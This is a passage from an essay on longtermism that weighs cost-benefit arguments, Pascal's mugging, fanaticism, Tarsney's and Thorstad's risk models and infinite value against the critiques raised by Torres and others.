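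The 0.1-point estimate is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that, in a large set of possible worlds that fit our evidence about this one, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That may be right, but it is only a judgement. On the harsh inputs, the package fails if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points, which leaves far less room for error than a count of 10^24 does. Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so it is worth spending up to $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points. They estimate that their pandemic measures would cost less than that, and pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 have happened often enough to give a rough idea of the risk.

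The package could pass this test without being the best way to help people. An American agency will pay millions of dollars to save one American life, while bednets save a life for about $4,000. If the package cuts the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 each. The best parts of the package may be much cheaper than the average, but a donor who cares only about living people and can send money anywhere has no clear reason to prefer the whole package to bednets.

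AI safety might be an exception. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, then on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, which puts the risk at 0.1%, $100 of AI safety spending saves an expected 0.008 lives, about a third as many as bednets. If the risk is 1%, it saves 0.08, about three times as many as bednets. So without future people, the comparison is close enough that reasonable disagreement about the risk can decide it. With 10^24 future lives, or even 10^14, longtermists get an overwhelming advantage for AI safety.

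Shulman and Thornley accept this limit and consider it a strength. In their view, the usual longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would have reason to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation and never come out. Voters would not accept this. Under a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, and Shulman and Thornley argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would.

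Benefits to people alive now would not justify everything longtermists want to fund. Refuges that help civilisation recover after a disaster do little for most people alive now, so Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund them only as far as present citizens are willing to pay.

Strong longtermists themselves limit their claims. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out that the standard case for longtermism covers a small set of risks and choices at the present level of spending. It doesn't establish that concern for the far future should determine most of what we do. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

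### Do the counts drive the priorities?

Torres also makes the factual claim that speculative counts of future lives set longtermists' priorities. Published arguments often rely heavily on these counts. Bostrom multiplies by them, and so do Greaves and MacAskill. Shulman and Thornley warn other longtermists against calculating benefits on longtermist assumptions and then asking governments to fund whatever looks cheap by ordinary standards. They cite a 2007 article by Matheny as an example.

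Balwit says longtermists instead choose causes by how important a problem is, how neglected it is and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. When she wrote in 2021, donors were spending roughly $200 million a year on longtermist causes, while the world was spending about $60 billion on ice cream. She says longtermists can therefore give their next donation to AI safety and still want society to spend far more on climate change.

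This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that longtermists want all the world's money, but the number of future lives still matters because importance includes the number of lives at stake. Extinction by pandemic and extinction by asteroid would prevent the same future lives, so that number cancels when longtermists compare them, leaving only the size of each risk and the cost of reducing it. The number matters when they compare either one with malaria, or with a disaster from which humanity would recover. Torres is therefore mostly right about why longtermists rank extinction above poverty, but the number of future lives can't explain why they rank AI above asteroids.

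Some longtermists don't mention the number of future lives when they give the main reason for their priorities. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that "our first priority should be to survive", because a civilisation that survives can go on to solve its other problems. That reason would still hold if the future lasted only a few thousand years.

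Belfield thinks that longtermists have generally moved on in this way. He says that the newer versions of the argument don't need simulated people or total utilitarianism. He thinks the argument works even if humanity stays on Earth for only as long as an average mammal species. Ord also appeals to virtue and to what we owe past generations. Belfield doesn't want to rely on tiny changes in risk either. He cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century and thinks that good policies might reduce existential risk by 1–10%. If he means 1% of Ord's estimate, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction would save an expected 13 million or so of the people alive today.

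His description fits Ord better than it fits Greaves and MacAskill. They repeat Bostrom's calculation for reducing risk by a millionth of a percentage point, with 10^14 lives in place of 10^16, and their main estimate still assumes some chance of a future beyond Earth. Reasons that don't depend on the number of future lives also have a practical weakness. A duty to past generations may show that extinction would be terrible, but a government can't use it to decide whether to spend a billion dollars or a trillion on making extinction slightly less likely.

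Public statements are weak evidence about motives. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to argue for cost-benefit analysis in politics, partly because most voters would reject the longtermist case. A longtermist who follows this advice will talk about the safety of people alive today, whatever first persuaded them. Conversely, someone who cites Bostrom's calculation may have already feared nuclear war or AI before finding it, and used it because it gave a precise answer.

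The causes longtermists support when the reasons conflict are better evidence. Greaves and MacAskill name two organisations working on asteroids that would benefit from substantially more funding. On their own figures, further asteroid detection beats bednets only if about 10^17 people are still to come, which would take some ten billion people on Earth at a time for a billion years, or some chance of settling space. The case for funding detection over bednets therefore depends on a large count. Support for pandemic preparedness is much harder to interpret, because someone who had never heard of longtermism could want it after living through COVID-19.

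## Can a small chance of so many lives decide what to do?

In an expected value calculation, a large enough outcome makes up for a tiny probability, so someone who thinks the figure of 10^58 lives is almost certainly wrong can still end up basing a decision on it. Bostrom's 2013 example, which Torres turned into the choice between two buttons, works this way. Given a 1% chance of 10^52 lives, cutting the risk by 10^-20 is worth 10^30 lives, although Bostrom's own wording, a hundred billion times a billion lives, amounts to only 10^20.

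Bostrom understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error strengthens his conclusion, though both figures are far above a billion lives. Even if the estimate of 10^52 lives had only a 10^-23 chance of being right, the action would still be worth as much, in expectation, as saving a billion people.

The largest count also tends to swamp all the others. Suppose someone is nearly sure that humanity will never leave Earth, but gives small probabilities to bigger futures:

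| Future lives | Probability | Contribution to expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | Nearly 1 | 10^16 |
| 10^35 | One in a million | 10^29 |
| 10^52 | One in a trillion | 10^40 |
| 10^58 | One in a quadrillion | 10^43 |

The least likely future supplies 99.9% of the expected total. A future with 10^58 lives contributes more than one with 10^52 unless it is at least a million times less likely. Nobody can judge the prospects for space travel and machine consciousness precisely enough to tell a probability of 10^-15 from one of 10^-21, yet the answer depends on that difference.

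### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom himself showed where this kind of reasoning can lead in *Pascal's Mugging*, a short dialogue from 2009. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can do this at one in 10 quadrillion, and values the money in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. That offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal, who maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

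The dialogue confirms Balwit's point that Bostrom has warned against this kind of reasoning, but it gives no rule for when to stop multiplying small probabilities by huge numbers of lives. Four years later Bostrom published the calculation with 10^52 lives, though he said only that one might argue for its conclusion.

Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of a large enough good to any certain modest good. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value is a fanatic in this sense. That includes total utilitarians, who think each extra happy life adds as much value as the last.

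Avoiding fanaticism is difficult, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 99.8%, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth of its value, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

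Someone who accepts every swap is reckless, in Beckstead and Thomas's term, which is nearly the same as being a fanatic. Someone who refuses a swap is timid, because they turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight drop in probability. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. That means denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

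Torres needs an answer to this puzzle too. The tickets give extra years of life to someone who already exists, so a person-affecting view doesn't avoid the puzzle.

Timidity has odd consequences. One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how much value there can be. Then if distant galaxies were full of happy lives long ago, the universe may already be near the limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would add almost no value. Another way is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so following this rule could mean ignoring an even chance of ten happy years. Beckstead and Thomas fix this problem by ignoring only the extreme best and worst outcomes, except to break ties, but they still find the result implausible.

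Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism in his paper *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the very distant future. The research has a minuscule chance of allowing a vast number of blissful minds to exist. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is better if the number of minds is large enough. This is very close to the conclusion that Torres finds monstrous.

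One of his arguments is that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, whom nobody can now affect. They might even have to reject the long shot while knowing that they would prefer it whatever they learned about those people. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds that the general principles behind this argument and a similar one from Beckstead and Thomas are inconsistent with fanaticism itself, although versions of the principles restricted to simple gambles can still support it.

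Calling Bostrom's calculation fanatical doesn't refute it, because every alternative to maximizing expected value also has strange implications. But longtermists can't present the calculation as plain arithmetic either, since by the same rule Pascal should give his wallet to a mugger who promises a large enough reward, however unlikely the mugger is to deliver it.

### Are the probabilities really tiny?

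Many longtermists think the comparison with the mugger is unfair because the risks they worry about are not tiny. Ord estimates the existential risk this century at one in six. But the value of an action depends on how much it changes the probability of a catastrophe, and a donor has no reason to spend money on a one-in-six risk if the money can't reduce it.

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, estimates how much $1 million might reduce the risk. His own deliberately low estimate is 2 × 10^-14. He derives others from published figures. Those for spending on biosecurity range from 6.4 × 10^-14 to 8 × 10^-10, and the highest, for spending on extinction risk in general, is 10^-7, or one in ten million.

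A small chance of making a difference can still be a reason to act. One vote is very unlikely to decide a large national election, yet few people think voters are being fanatical. Small contributions also add up. Shulman and Thornley estimate that their proposed $400 billion package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least one in a thousand, and a government that ignored a probability that large would be negligent. Petra Kosonen, in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, argues that longtermism can hold even if we discount very small probabilities.

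However, pooling money does not make a very large future any more likely. If a government could cut the risk of extinction by one in a thousand, almost all the expected value of doing so might still come from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of 10^58 lives. The charge of fanaticism would then apply to the government's reliance on that tiny chance of a very large future, rather than to its power to prevent a catastrophe.

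### Tarsney's model

Tarsney builds a model that includes both probabilities. In it, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, which saves about 333 lives (10,000 years of healthy life), or on reducing existential risk, which raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10^-14. He gets the last figure by assuming that if everyone worked on nothing else for those thousand years, they could raise the chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour.

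Surviving the thousand years might not make a lasting difference. Humanity could die out soon afterwards, or, if it had already died out, another civilisation could take its place. Tarsney assumes that events like these happen at a constant rate of r per year, so the chance that the difference lasts t years is e^(-rt). If V(t) is the value that civilisation produces in year t, the expected value of the spending is

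2 × 10^-14 × ∫ V(t) e^(-rt) dt

where t starts a thousand years from now.

In one version of the model, humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year, for up to 500 million years. If r is one in a million, civilisation lasts about a million years on average, which gives 6 × 10^15 years of healthy life. Multiplying by 2 × 10^-14 gives 120 years, compared with 10,000 from public health. Reducing existential risk does more good only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year. Tarsney considers this threshold extremely demanding, but it depends heavily on what the money can achieve. If $1 million lowers the risk by 10^-10, and the future Earth produces a hundred times as much value, the threshold rises to 0.6% per year.

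In the other version, people begin to settle the stars in a thousand years and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, and the average star supports 300 million people. Reducing existential risk is then the better option if r is below about 1.35 in 10,000 per year, or roughly 1.3% per century.

These results rest on single guesses, so Tarsney next asks what happens if we are unsure. He suggests that we should give at least these probabilities to futures that favour longtermism:

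- Humanity settles the stars: one in a thousand
- If it does, r is no more than one in a million per year: one in a thousand
- If it does, it travels at 80% of the speed of light or faster: one in a hundred
- If it does, it runs simulated minds on the energy of whole stars, with about 10^25 lives around each at any time: one in a million

With only the first two, existential risk already beats public health by a factor of 47. With all four, the factor is at least 160 billion. Existential risk comes out ahead even without digital minds, but almost all of the margin comes from futures in which humanity settles the stars, is very stable and runs digital minds. The probability of all three together is one in a trillion. The chance that the $1 million makes the difference and that the future is also like this is about 2 × 10^-26.

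Tarsney says the case for longtermism could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10^-18 or less. For someone more optimistic about spaceflight and about what the money can do, that probability might be 10^-8 or higher. An anonymous reviewer told him the chance of digital minds on this scale, or of very fast space travel, might be as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits the evidence doesn't settle it. At 10^-1000, even 10^58 lives would add almost nothing to the expected value.

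### What if the danger never passes?

Thorstad accepts expected value and the total view for the sake of argument, and attacks the assumption that surviving this century gives humanity a long future. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he supposes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

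v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + ...] = v(1 − r)/r

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The expected value becomes v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r, which is fv more than the original value. Even eliminating this century's risk therefore adds no more than the value of one century, however many people could live in principle.

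If the risk is 20% per century, for example, the future is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises that value to 0.82/0.2 = 4.1, a gain of 0.1 centuries. If the risk is 2% per century, the future is worth 49 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises that to 49.1. The gain is the same because a lower risk makes the expected future longer, but also means that cutting the risk by a tenth removes less of it.

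If v is ten billion lives, reducing a 20% risk by Bostrom's 10^-20 is worth about half a billionth of a life. On his own assumptions, it would be worth 10^30 lives. This is awkward for longtermists who say that the risk is very high, because unless it passes, the people they save this century will probably have few descendants.

The simple model limits how long the future lasts, but not how many people can live at once. Bostrom's figures imply 10^29 emulations around a single star. Suppose humanity surrounds the Sun with computers in ten centuries and the risk stays at 20% per century throughout. It has about an 11% chance of getting that far, and could then expect four more centuries. Even so, Bostrom's tiny cut in risk would be worth about 500 million lives. Thorstad does consider growth, and finds that if value grows with the cube of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth about 60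 times the value of the present century, which is still modest. But he doesn't model a sudden jump to an enormous digital population.

The usual longtermist reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the coming period. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk then falls to a lower level, s, cutting this century's risk by f is worth

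fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The second term is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. With a risk of 20% during the dangerous period, cutting this century's risk by a tenth has the following value, in present centuries:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
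| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The time of perils can therefore save the longtermist argument only if it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Bostrom's 10^58 lives would be spread over more than 300 million centuries, so the later risk would have to fall to around one in 300 million per century, far below any risk in the table.

Thorstad finds three arguments for such a fall in risk inconclusive. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad says neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad objects that in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists blame technology, and that societies may not spend as wisely as the model assumes.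 Settling space would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 per century. A hostile AI or an engineered pathogen that killed everyone on Earth might well reach Mars too.

Thorstad leaves out a fourth argument, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by giving a single power control of civilisation and the ability to manage every other risk. He says it raises too many questions for one paper. This gap is important because Bostrom derived 10^58 in a chapter about such a power. A single power could end the dangerous period without growing wiser over centuries or waiting for distant colonies, but it might preserve a terrible future as easily as a good one.

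Longtermists also don't have to be confident that the danger will pass. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Thorstad's case requires a very large future to be extremely unlikely. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in 100 million per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1,600 centuries, even if it is worth almost nothing otherwise. Thorstad has answered in online discussion that even a one-in-100,000 probability that the danger is temporary (the "time of perils" hypothesis) reduces the value longtermists claim by five orders of magnitude, and that other doubts can reduce it further. Five orders of magnitude is a serious reduction from 10^14, but it still leaves 10^53 if the starting number is 10^58. A longtermist who accepts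 the largest count can therefore concede most of Thorstad's doubts, but only by relying on small probabilities again.

### Should the number be infinity?

In the reply to Balwit, Torres suggests that 10^58 is too small a number for longtermists to use. Some physicists have speculated that a civilisation could escape the death of its universe by tunnelling into another, perhaps repeatedly. If there is any chance of this, Torres says, the calculation should use infinity instead. Longtermists would then face Pascal's wager, in which the prize is infinite, and not merely Pascal's mugging.

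Torres is right about where unlimited expected value reasoning leads. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any guaranteed finite good. But infinity can't replace 10^58 in the calculation, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of infinite value and a 99% chance of it both have infinite expected value. A donation to malaria prevention also has some tiny chance of leading to an infinite future, so its expected value is infinite too, and the calculation can't rank it against AI safety or doing nothing.

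Bostrom addressed the problem in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), so Torres is wrong to say that nobody seems to be addressing it. Bostrom argued that if the universe already contains infinite amounts of good and bad, nothing we do can change the total, so a theory that ranks actions by the total seems to make them all equally good. Wilkinson explains in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that adding an infinite positive sum to an infinite negative one gives no defined answer. Current physics suggests that the universe may be like this, so the difficulty arises for every theory that adds up value across the universe, whether or not the theory supports longtermism.

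One repair philosophers have proposed is to choose a point in space and time, add up the value within a certain distance of it in each of two possible worlds, and then increase the distance. A world is better if, whatever the starting point, its total stays higher beyond some distance. By this method, saving a finite number of lives can improve an infinite universe. The simplest version fails because distances in time depend on how fast an observer is moving, but Wilkinson offers a modified version that gives every observer the same answer.

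Thorstad doubts that humanity could produce infinite value, because it can reach only a finite amount of space. Torres's scenario of escaping to other universes is meant to get around that limit, and nobody can show that its probability is exactly zero. For someone who maximises expected value without limit, any nonzero chance of infinite value makes the 10^58 lives irrelevant.
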